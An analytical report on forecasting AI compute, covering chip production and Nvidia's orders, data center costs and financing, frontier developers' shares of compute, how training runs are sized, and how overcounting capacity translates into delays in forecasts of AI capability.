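Enverus's 30% share for AI in 2030 may be too low. Dean's 3% for 2023 and Enverus's 20–25% for 2025 measure different things, but together they suggest that AI's share rose several-fold in two years. That growth would have to nearly stop for the share to reach only 30% by 2030. AI companies can also outbid phone makers for wafers if AI chips earn more per wafer.

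Enverus's forecast of annual output looks even further from Europe 2031's. It expects AI chip production to grow from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. Europe 2031's growth of 1.25x to a total of 370 GW means adding 74 GW in 2031 alone. Most of this gap probably comes from a difference in units. The Nvidia and Google chips that Epoch AI lists for 2023 were rated at about 1.1 GW in total, without servers or cooling. Enverus's 1.2 GW is so close to this that it almost certainly counts only the power of the chips.

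A data center needs about 2.3 times as much power as its chips alone (1.74 × 1.3), because servers, other IT equipment and cooling also draw power. Enverus's 25 GW of chips would therefore need about 57 GW of facility power, with a range of 41–79 GW. The gap between 57 GW and Europe 2031's 74 GW is small for forecasts this far ahead, and a higher AI share of EUV capacity could explain it. A forecaster who compared 25 GW directly with 74 GW would conclude that chipmakers could fill only a third of the data centers Europe 2031 expects.

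### Orders and purchase commitments

For the next year or two, chipmakers' accounts are better evidence than models of their factories, but they contain several large figures that are easy to confuse. One is outstanding orders, meaning what customers have asked to buy. In November 2025, Nvidia executives cited more than $500 billion in outstanding orders for Blackwell and Rubin, according to *Nvidia's $57 billion quarter shows the AI boom isn't slowing down* (Jacobs, 2025). By August 2026, Nvidia's outlook had reached $1 trillion over three years, and an analyst on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) estimated that its new guidance added about $200 billion more.

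Orders cover several years of deliveries. Amazon plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs from the third quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 through the second quarter of fiscal 2029, an average of 250,000 per quarter over eight quarters. A forecaster who counted all 2 million when Nvidia announced the deal would count some of them up to two years early.

Supply commitments are what Nvidia has promised to buy from its own suppliers. They rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the two quarters to October 2026, mostly because of multiyear agreements for memory, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported. Nvidia expects to fulfill them on this schedule:

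| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate dates | Supply commitments ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | November 2026 – January 2027 | 69 |
| 2028 | February 2027 – January 2028 | 203 |
| 2029 | February 2028 – January 2029 | 92 |
| 2030 and later | from February 2029 | 26 |

These commitments make Nvidia's forecast of about 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) fairly credible. Its results and guidance for fiscal 2027 add up to about $425 billion, so that growth would bring revenue to about $740 billion. Nvidia also expects a gross margin of 72–73%, which implies that the goods will cost a little over $200 billion, almost exactly the amount it has committed to buy. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia may sell some of those parts a year later and suppliers may deliver late.

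Larger totals from the same accounts are less useful. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) gives Nvidia's future commitments as $518 billion, and Tom's Hardware gives $540 billion. Hardwareluxx's total includes $102 billion for cloud services and data center leases, so neither figure measures chip supply.

### How large the chip shortage is

Customers want more chips than Nvidia can make. In August their forecasts pointed to 100% growth in the next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected to supply only enough for 70%. Chip supply would therefore cover about 85% of the planned spending (1.7 ÷ 2). In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. These figures may overstate the shortage, since customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more, as developers do in the Texas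 grid queue.

Packaging and memory are scarce, as Dean expected. Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November, also listed wafers and substrates (the boards on which chips are mounted) as scarce, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Wafers may be running short earlier than Dean thought. Nvidia is paying to expand production, partly through nearly $3 billion in agreements with the packaging company Amkor, and expects the shortage to last at least through January 2028.

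When chip supply is the limit, losing a customer doesn't necessarily reduce the world's total compute. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported that the US Commerce Department issued new export controls in the week of Nvidia's November results, and that Kress still expected strong performance because demand far exceeded supply. Nvidia's guidance already assumed no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centers.

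### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers publish revenue more often than unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with the part of data center revenue that comes from computing hardware, recently 80–85%, which leaves out most networking equipment. It splits this revenue among chip types using comments from earnings calls, then divides each amount by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI puts the average price at $33,000–42,000 for a B200 and $38,000–49,000 for its successor, the B300.

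Figures from Nvidia allow one good check of Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the model's total is about 7% lower than Nvidia's. Taking the 6 million as a count of chips would have overstated Nvidia's total by 7.5 million H100e.

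The same method gives a rough estimate for 2026. Nvidia's results and guidance imply about $390 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2027, including about $320 billion for computing hardware. At $43,000 per B300, that would buy about 7.5 million chips, or 19 million H100e if a B300 has the same 8-bit speed as a B200. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, which suggests a total of about 31 million H100e from all chipmakers.

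A second estimate uses Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt. The company says it can earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of Hopper capacity, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. If these figures refer to facility power and all the revenue came from Blackwell, the same $390 billion would equip about 16 GW, and world sales would be about 24 million H100e. This is close to Dean's 25 million for 2026, while the first estimate is higher. Added to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, the two estimates give a total of 44–51 million.

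Growth of 75% in 2027 would bring Nvidia's data center revenue to about $690 billion. If all of that were spent on Rubin, it would equip about 17 GW and supply 37 million H100e, and the total from all chipmakers would be about 62 million. If it were all spent on Blackwell, the total would be about 43 million. Cumulative sales would reach 87–113 million H100e by the end of 2027, which makes Dean's 100 million look plausible. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt is based on a customer who buys its full range of products.

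The chips sold worldwide in 2027 would need about 22–35 GW of IT power by this calculation, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW of new IT capacity in the United States alone that year. Some of that capacity will hold ordinary servers, and chip sales may be higher than estimated here. Even so, filling most of the new US capacity with AI chips would take most of the world's output. Some buildings that open on time in 2027 may therefore have to wait for chips.

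### From sale to operation

Chips also take time to go into use after they are sold. Epoch AI gives two estimates of how much of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 was installed by then: 16 million and 12 million. It counts only chips sold at least one quarter earlier for the first and at least two quarters earlier for the second.

The lag removes so many chips because buyers acquired so many recently. At 3x annual growth, the formula for construction delays gives 15 million and 12 million, close to Epoch AI's counts.

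Evidence on installation times supports the shorter lag. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia says the largest cloud companies brought their first Rubin systems into production in about one month, half as long as the previous generation took. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company has received anything, so the full lag is longer than the installation time. The lag could also grow again if chips arrive before buildings have power.

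If the total compute sold doubles during 2027, a one-quarter lag between sale and operation would leave about 84% of it operating at the end of the year. Of the 87–113 million H100e sold, 73–95 million would then be in use, so Dean's 100 million looks slightly high as a forecast of installed compute.

Forecasters need to allow for this lag only when they start from chip sales. When Epoch AI lists a building as operating on a certain date, that date already accounts for installation, so allowing another quarter would count the delay twice.

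### The cost of a gigawatt

In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility connections. At a peak PUE of 1.3, the average for its sites, the portfolio's 10 GW of facility power contains 7.7 GW of IT power and costs about $292 billion. The cost would be $317 billion at a peak PUE of 1.2 and $271 billion at 1.4, because a higher PUE leaves less of the power for computers.

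Huang gave a figure twice as high on the August call, when he said that a gigawatt of data center cost $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier.

| Illustrative cost of the portfolio ($ billion) | 10 GW announced | 5.1 GW eventually built | 3.1 GW by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, $38 billion per GW of IT power | 292 | 149 | 91 |
| Huang, $60 billion per GW of facility power | 600 | 306 | 186 |

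Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every chip because chip prices per watt have barely changed historically. But Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt has more than doubled since Hopper, which suggests that prices per watt are no longer stable. Huang's $40 billion figure for Rubin may be too high for a typical site, since it includes accelerators from Nvidia's partner Groq that he said most data centers wouldn't use. However, Nvidia plans to raise prices in fiscal 2028 to cover the cost of memory. For buildings that open in 2027 and 2028, the cost is probably between Epoch's figure and Huang's, and closer to Huang's.

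A higher price per gigawatt reduces the advantage of new chips for a buyer who is short of money. Each watt of Rubin provides 2.3 times as much compute as a watt of B200s. But Nvidia also earns 1.6 times as much revenue per gigawatt, so each dollar spent on its equipment buys only about 1.5 times as much compute. A forecaster who thinks money is the limit should use 1.5 rather than 2.3.

The largest companies could pay for the whole portfolio. Nvidia expects the five biggest cloud companies to have capital expenditures of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Even if the portfolio cost $600 billion, that would be less than a third of the total for those two years. Dean had expected all AI data center spending to be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. His figures aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's, because cloud companies also buy other things and other companies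 also buy AI chips, but spending has grown faster than he expected.

The price of compute has also fallen more slowly than Dean expected. He assumed a total cost of $15,000 per H100e in 2027, but at Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, a site full of Rubin chips costs nearly $28,000 per H100e. At that price, producing and installing Dean's 60 million H100e in 2027 would cost about $1.7 trillion instead of about $0.9 trillion. Google's and Amazon's own chips may cost less, which would lower the total.

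### OpenAI's spending plans

AI developers have much smaller budgets than the cloud companies, and mostly rent their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Reports have put its planned spending through 2030 at $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion.

Even the largest total implies a sharp slowdown. If each total includes the $50 billion for 2026 and spending then grows at a constant rate, the growth rates and the final year's spending are:

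| Reported total through 2030 ($ billion) | Annual growth in spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 45% | 220 |
| 750 | 57% | 300 |
| 856 | 65% | 370 |

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 65% growth in spending would buy about 2.1 times as much compute each year (1.65 × 1.3), and 45% growth would buy 1.9 times as much. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year. A forecaster who extends that trend to 2030 therefore assumes that either OpenAI will spend far more than reported or compute will become much cheaper.

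OpenAI paid $16 billion for compute in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW, which works out to roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for a year. At that price, the spending in the table would rent 17–28 GW in 2030, or 11–19 GW if newer chips raise the price by half. Nvidia says that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 GW of Nvidia systems through 2030, so the reported budgets could probably cover them. The planned commitments are less certain, since Nvidia and OpenAI still had no definitive agreement months after they first announced 10 GW.

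### Whether lenders will pay

AI developers need other companies to pay for their data centers up front. Nvidia acknowledges that the leading developers are growing faster than their finances and credit ratings can support. It has invested nearly $50 billion in them and has arranged for six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors.

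Nvidia is also providing $105 billion in credit support for a campus in Ohio that will initially supply OpenAI with 4.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI developers that it backs with its balance sheet in this way. That would be roughly $185 billion, or 5–7 GW of capacity.

An order for Nvidia's equipment is weaker evidence that the buyer can pay when Nvidia helps finance the buyer. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) notes that some customers need Nvidia's financial backing to buy its equipment. Nvidia has also promised $32 billion to smaller AI cloud companies, partly as guaranteed minimum revenue that makes it easier for them to borrow. IT Masters Mag reports that these commitments can shrink or lapse if the companies don't raise the rest of the money and install the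 equipment on time.

Projects that share backers are also more likely to fail together. If Nvidia's profits fell or lenders lost confidence in AI, several developers could lose their financing at once.

Lenders have shown little sign so far of holding back construction. Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic's finances in early 2026 support this. Its quarterly spending on compute was reportedly set to double to about $6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $24 billion, while its annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion by May.

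Rental prices also give lenders some reassurance. Customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original price, Kress said in November, and rents for B300s had risen more than 60% since their introduction. If a developer fails to pay, its lenders could therefore rent the chips to someone else. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz cautioned in Observer that "nobody knows how long that pricing power is sustained." A lender who finances a campus for 20 years needs demand to last much longer than the current shortage.

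In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditures of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

In the longer term, the size of the economy becomes a limit. Capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI calculates that after that, growth of 4x a year would require AI spending to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Nvidia's forecast for the five largest cloud companies implies spending growth of about 60% in 2027.

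Chip supply looks like the tighter limit through 2027, since Nvidia expects to sell everything it can make. Money is more likely to limit the capacity promised for 2029 and 2030, which depends on loans that nobody has made yet.

### Chips and money for the portfolio

Chip supply alone is unlikely to reduce the illustrative portfolio. Its 5.5 million H100e are about 5–6% of the 87–113 million that chipmakers may have sold by the end of 2027, and the owner has until about September 2028 to buy them. An owner with a weak credit rating could still have to wait for chips behind larger customers who pay in advance.

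Money could matter more than chip supply. Suppose the owner can raise $150 billion by the end of 2028. At Epoch AI's costs, the 3.1 GW expected by then needs only $91 billion, so the budget doesn't lower the forecast. At Huang's $60 billion per gigawatt, the budget pays for only 2.5 GW, and the portfolio falls from the 5.5 million H100e expected with full financing to about 4.4 million. A forecaster who gives each cost an even chance would expect about 5 million.

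## How much installed compute reaches one training run

A forecaster who knew exactly how many AI chips were operating worldwide could still misjudge the size of the largest training run several-fold. Many chips belong to companies that don't develop frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The companies that do also need chips to serve users and run experiments.

### Developers' shares of world compute

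OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had 0.2 GW of power capacity when 2023 ended. Capacity tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year and reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers held roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents on those three dates, assuming that each year's additions held the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. The 2025 figure is 11% of the world's operating compute if chips take one quarter to install and 14% if they take two. Epoch AI reports this share as 10–15%.

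The largest doubt is whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives IT power a 90% chance, partly because assuming facility power leads to a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI had also favored IT power because it fit better with an estimate based on OpenAI's spending. The agreement between the power-based and spending-based estimates is therefore weaker evidence than if Epoch AI had chosen IT power without considering spending.

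In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave figures for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
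| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute. Whether that holds depends on how quickly companies install chips. With a two-quarter lag, 12 million H100e would be operating, and 6.1 million would be 51% of them.

Counting owned chips can greatly overstate a developer's compute, as the figures for Google and Meta show. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of this was operating and that DeepMind used 46% of the operating part, since about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business and some of the rest to products such as advertising. Epoch AI acknowledges that the DeepMind share involves a lot of guesswork and could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The Anthropic figure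 is weak for a different reason, which is that it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they can rent it to anyone. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centers in mid-2026. Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for its own lab. SpaceX had also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e, starting in October.

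### How long developers can outgrow the industry

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as other users have chips it can take over. If the developer's compute grows by a factor of g_d each year and the world's by g_w, its share after t years is

> share = starting share × (g_d ÷ g_w)^t

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In one example, Epoch AI starts with a 20% share and assumes the two developers' compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share would then rise by a third each year, doubling in about 2.5 years and passing 80% within five. Once their share can't rise any further, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total supply.

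The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. If the two developers grew 3.5x a year instead of 4x, their share would take 4.5 years to double. If all five leading developers grew 4x a year from a combined 38%, they would need the world's entire supply in about 3.4 years. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, because chips would continue to improve and the stock could keep growing even if spending didn't.

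A shortfall in construction doesn't have to reduce a leading developer's compute by the same percentage, as long as the developer can increase its share of the world total. Suppose a forecaster expects a developer to have 15% of the world's compute, but the world total comes in 20% below the forecast. The developer can still get the planned amount by taking about 19% of the smaller total. Once it can no longer increase its share, any further shortfall would reduce its compute by the same percentage as the world total.

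However, taking over other users' chips is expensive, and many are already committed under long-term contracts. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the chips are Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was paying $1.20–1.50 per H100e-hour for the compute it rented in late 2025.

OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity would have to grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, compared with about 3x a year over the previous two years.

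The 12 GW needs discounting like any other announced capacity. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI at 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. Growing steadily from 5.5 GW to 12 GW would average about 8.3 GW during 2027, which would cost about $110 billion at the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025. But the largest of its reported spending plans, $856 billion through 2030, implies only about $83 billion for 2027 if spending grows at a constant rate, enough to finish the year with about 7 GW. OpenAI could reach 12 GW by spending more of that money early or finding cheaper compute.

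### How developers divide their compute

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 makes assumptions about how the leading developer divides its compute. He calls them a best guess, and the last column also depends on the scenario's premise that AI systems will be doing much of the research by then.

| Assumed use of the leader's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
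| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI systems that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving users | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The best evidence on how AI companies actually divide their compute comes from their spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that only 9.6% of the R&D spending went to final training runs, the ones that produced released models. This was about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year.

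Much of the apparent conflict between this and Dean's 40% comes from definitions. Investor documents classify $3 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending, or 44% of the total, as training, which is close to Dean's share. Most of that money must have gone to things other than the final runs of released models, such as trial runs and unreleased models. A forecaster who assigned all 40% to one model would greatly overestimate its training compute.

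Denain and Wu found similar patterns at two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Spending shares probably understate the fraction of computing operations that went to final runs, because developers keep chips busier during a final run than during experiments.

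Serving users has taken a growing share of OpenAI's compute. In 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still accounted for about a tenth of R&D compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's compute that year. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is growing too. Valued at customer prices, it has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

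These annual shares can't go directly into the formula for training compute, which needs the share of chips a run uses at one time. A run that occupies 20% of a developer's chips for 90 days uses about 5% of a year's compute (0.20 × 90 ÷ 365). Assuming that one run occupies 20% of the chips is therefore consistent with the spending data, even though final runs used much less than 20% of the year's compute.

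Two OpenAI runs provide a more direct check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000–100,000 H100s in mid-2024, when OpenAI had about 200,000 H100e, so the run used 20–50% of its compute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 Blackwell chips would be about 14% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share if the run took place well into 2026.

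Reports of the Astra run also show how easily a chip count can be misreported. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) described the hardware as more than 100,000 server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so the total would be over 7 million GPUs, or nearly as much compute as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

### When the largest run doesn't grow with capacity

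OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025, but its main new model, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reasoning methods in post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after pretraining it on a very large body of text. From late 2024, these methods made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

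Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

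A forecast based on capacity would have missed this. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. In spring 2025 OpenAI had perhaps 560,000 H100e. Running 20% of them for 90 days at 40% utilization would have given one training run about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, fairly close to the 10^27 needed.

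Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would return to larger runs, and OpenAI said that Astra was its largest run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, which is how many OpenAI's eight buildings in Abilene would hold at 50,000 each. Capacity therefore gives a forecaster a reasonable estimate of the largest run a developer could attempt, but the developer may choose much smaller runs for years.

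### Combining sites

A developer with chips at several sites can't always use them for the same run. During pretraining, groups of chips process different pieces of text and calculate how each parameter should change. They then average these changes, called gradients, before starting the next step. Chips in the same building exchange gradients over very fast connections, but exchanges between distant sites can take long enough to leave chips idle.

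Suppose a model with 10 trillion parameters trains at two equal sites. With one byte per parameter, each site has to send 10 terabytes at every step, which takes 8 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. If the calculations take 20 seconds and the chips can't work during the exchange, they are busy for only 20 of every 28 seconds. Utilization falls from 40% to 29%, and the second site adds 43% to the compute instead of doubling it. A link ten times as fast would nearly eliminate the loss, but the developer would have to arrange it before training began.

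Dean thought OpenAI could use at most about 100,000 H100s for a single run in 2024, because it rented from at least three providers and its sites were probably not connected well enough. Astra also trained at one site. But distance matters less in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Remote sites can generate the attempts and send back text, which is much smaller than a full set of gradients. Dean expected post-training to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027, which would make it easier to spread training over several sites.

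### Utilization and duration

Reinforcement learning also lowers utilization, because generating attempts uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, partly because the Chinese developers used chips with slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Dean's forecast uses 30–40%. So 40% is reasonable for efficient pretraining but too high for a run that is mostly reinforcement learning. If a run spent half its chip time at 40% utilization and half at 10%, the average would be 25%.

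A longer run performs more operations, but if it has to finish by a certain date, it also has to start earlier, when the developer has fewer chips. Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year and a run uses the same chips from start to finish. For a run that lasts d years and ends on a fixed date,

> training compute is proportional to d × g^(−d)

If a training run must end by a fixed date and uses only the chips available when it starts, its total compute is proportional to d × g^(−d), where d is its length in years and g is the annual growth factor of capacity. This is largest when d = 1 ÷ ln(g), or about 8.7 months at 4x annual growth. At that growth rate, doubling a run from 90 to 180 days would increase its compute by only 42%, because the longer run would have to start earlier, with fewer chips. Very long runs therefore rarely make sense while capacity is growing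 quickly, since a developer that waits can start with many more chips.

Developers can also pause training even when chips are available. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks over safety concerns and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported a broader training pause in September. The chips stayed installed and could do other work, so a forecaster should subtract such a pause from the run's duration and leave the capacity count unchanged. A two-week pause removes about 16% of the compute from a run allotted 90 days.

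### The portfolio's training run

With B200 chips, the illustrative portfolio should have 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2028. If one developer uses the whole portfolio and puts 20% of it on a single run for 90 days, at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, the run performs

> 2.9 million × 0.20 × (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 s) ≈ 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The run would start in January 2029 and finish around the beginning of April. Without the discounts for cancellations and delays, the full 10 GW would provide 9.3 million H100e and support a run of about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP.

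| Illustrative training run (FLOP) | Discounted portfolio, 3.1 GW | Full portfolio, 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| B200 in every building | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Rubin in two-thirds of the IT power, B200 in the rest | 6.8 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The mixed row is the more realistic one. Counting all 10 GW makes the run 3.2 times too large in both rows.

The developer's choices matter even more than this discount. With B200s, a run that used 10% of the chips at 25% utilization would perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, while one that used 40% at 40% utilization would perform 7.1 × 10^27, more than six times as much with the same number of installed chips.

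The discount can also matter less if the run has to stay at one site. A completed 1 GW site with B200s holds about 930,000 H100e. The discounted portfolio's run needs 580,000 and fits at one site, but the full portfolio's run needs 1.86 million, which takes two. If the developer couldn't connect them, its largest run would be about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and counting all 10 GW would overstate the run by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3.2.

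In that case, the chance that at least one large site opens on time matters more than the total expected power. If each of the portfolio's ten sites opens its full 1 GW at once and the sites' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is operating by the end of 2028 is about 99%. If one shared condition determines how many open on time, the chance is only 72%, the same as for each individual site already under construction.

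## What a miscount does to forecasts of AI progress

Counting all 10 GW of the illustrative portfolio makes the estimate of its training run 3.2 times too large. AI capability forecasters usually want to know when something will happen, so they need to convert an error in compute into an error in time. The result depends on whether they have misjudged the amount of compute or how fast it grows.

### From an overcount to a delay

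Suppose compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a forecaster overestimates it by the same factor k on every date. The true amount has to grow by a further factor of k to reach the forecast, which takes

> delay (years) = ln k ÷ ln g

For the portfolio's 3.2x overcount, solving the slip formula for the delay gives about 9 months if compute grows 5x a year and 20 months if it grows 2x.

| Overcount | Delay at 2x growth (months) | 3x | 4x | 5x |
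|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2x | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 3.2x | 20 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

An overcount therefore throws a forecast off by more time when growth is slow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies similar reasoning to a deliberate slowdown. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so giving up a large share of their compute would set US developers back less than most people expect. At 3x annual growth, a developer that gave up half of its compute would fall less than eight months behind its previous schedule.

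The factor k should cover all the compute a developer can use, including what it already has. If the portfolio's owner already operated 2 GW with similar chips, the forecast would be 12 GW and the true capacity 5.1 GW. The overcount would be about 2.4x instead of 3.2x, and the delay at 3x annual growth would be 9 months instead of 13.

### When the growth rate is wrong

An error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster expects compute to grow 4x a year and it grows 3x, the forecast is 1.33 times actual compute after one year and 4.2 times after five. A milestone that needs 10 times today's compute arrives 5 months later than forecast, and one that needs 1,000 times arrives 16 months later.

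Overestimating construction can look at first like overestimating the growth rate, but the overcount then levels off at a constant factor. Forecasters know fairly well how much compute is operating today, so their forecasts start out roughly correct. Suppose companies plan to triple their compute every year but install only half of each planned addition. Starting from 1, the plan rises to 3, 9 and 27, while the actual amount rises to 2, 5 and 14. The overcount grows from 1.5x to 1.8x to 1.9x but never exceeds 2x, so actual compute reaches each planned level at most 8 months late.

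The delay keeps growing only if the share of announced capacity that companies install keeps falling. For forecasts five or more years ahead, whether that share is falling therefore matters more than its exact level.

### A model linking time horizon to compute

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

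Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

> Y = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A measures the quality of algorithms, scaled so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The function F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The only initial assumption about F is that it is differentiable.

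In the second equation, E is the compute researchers use for experiments. Algorithms improve faster when E is larger, and λ sets how much faster. β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. λ and β are both positive.

Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives the growth rate of the time horizon:

> growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

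Growth here means the change in the natural logarithm per year. γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute, with algorithms held fixed.

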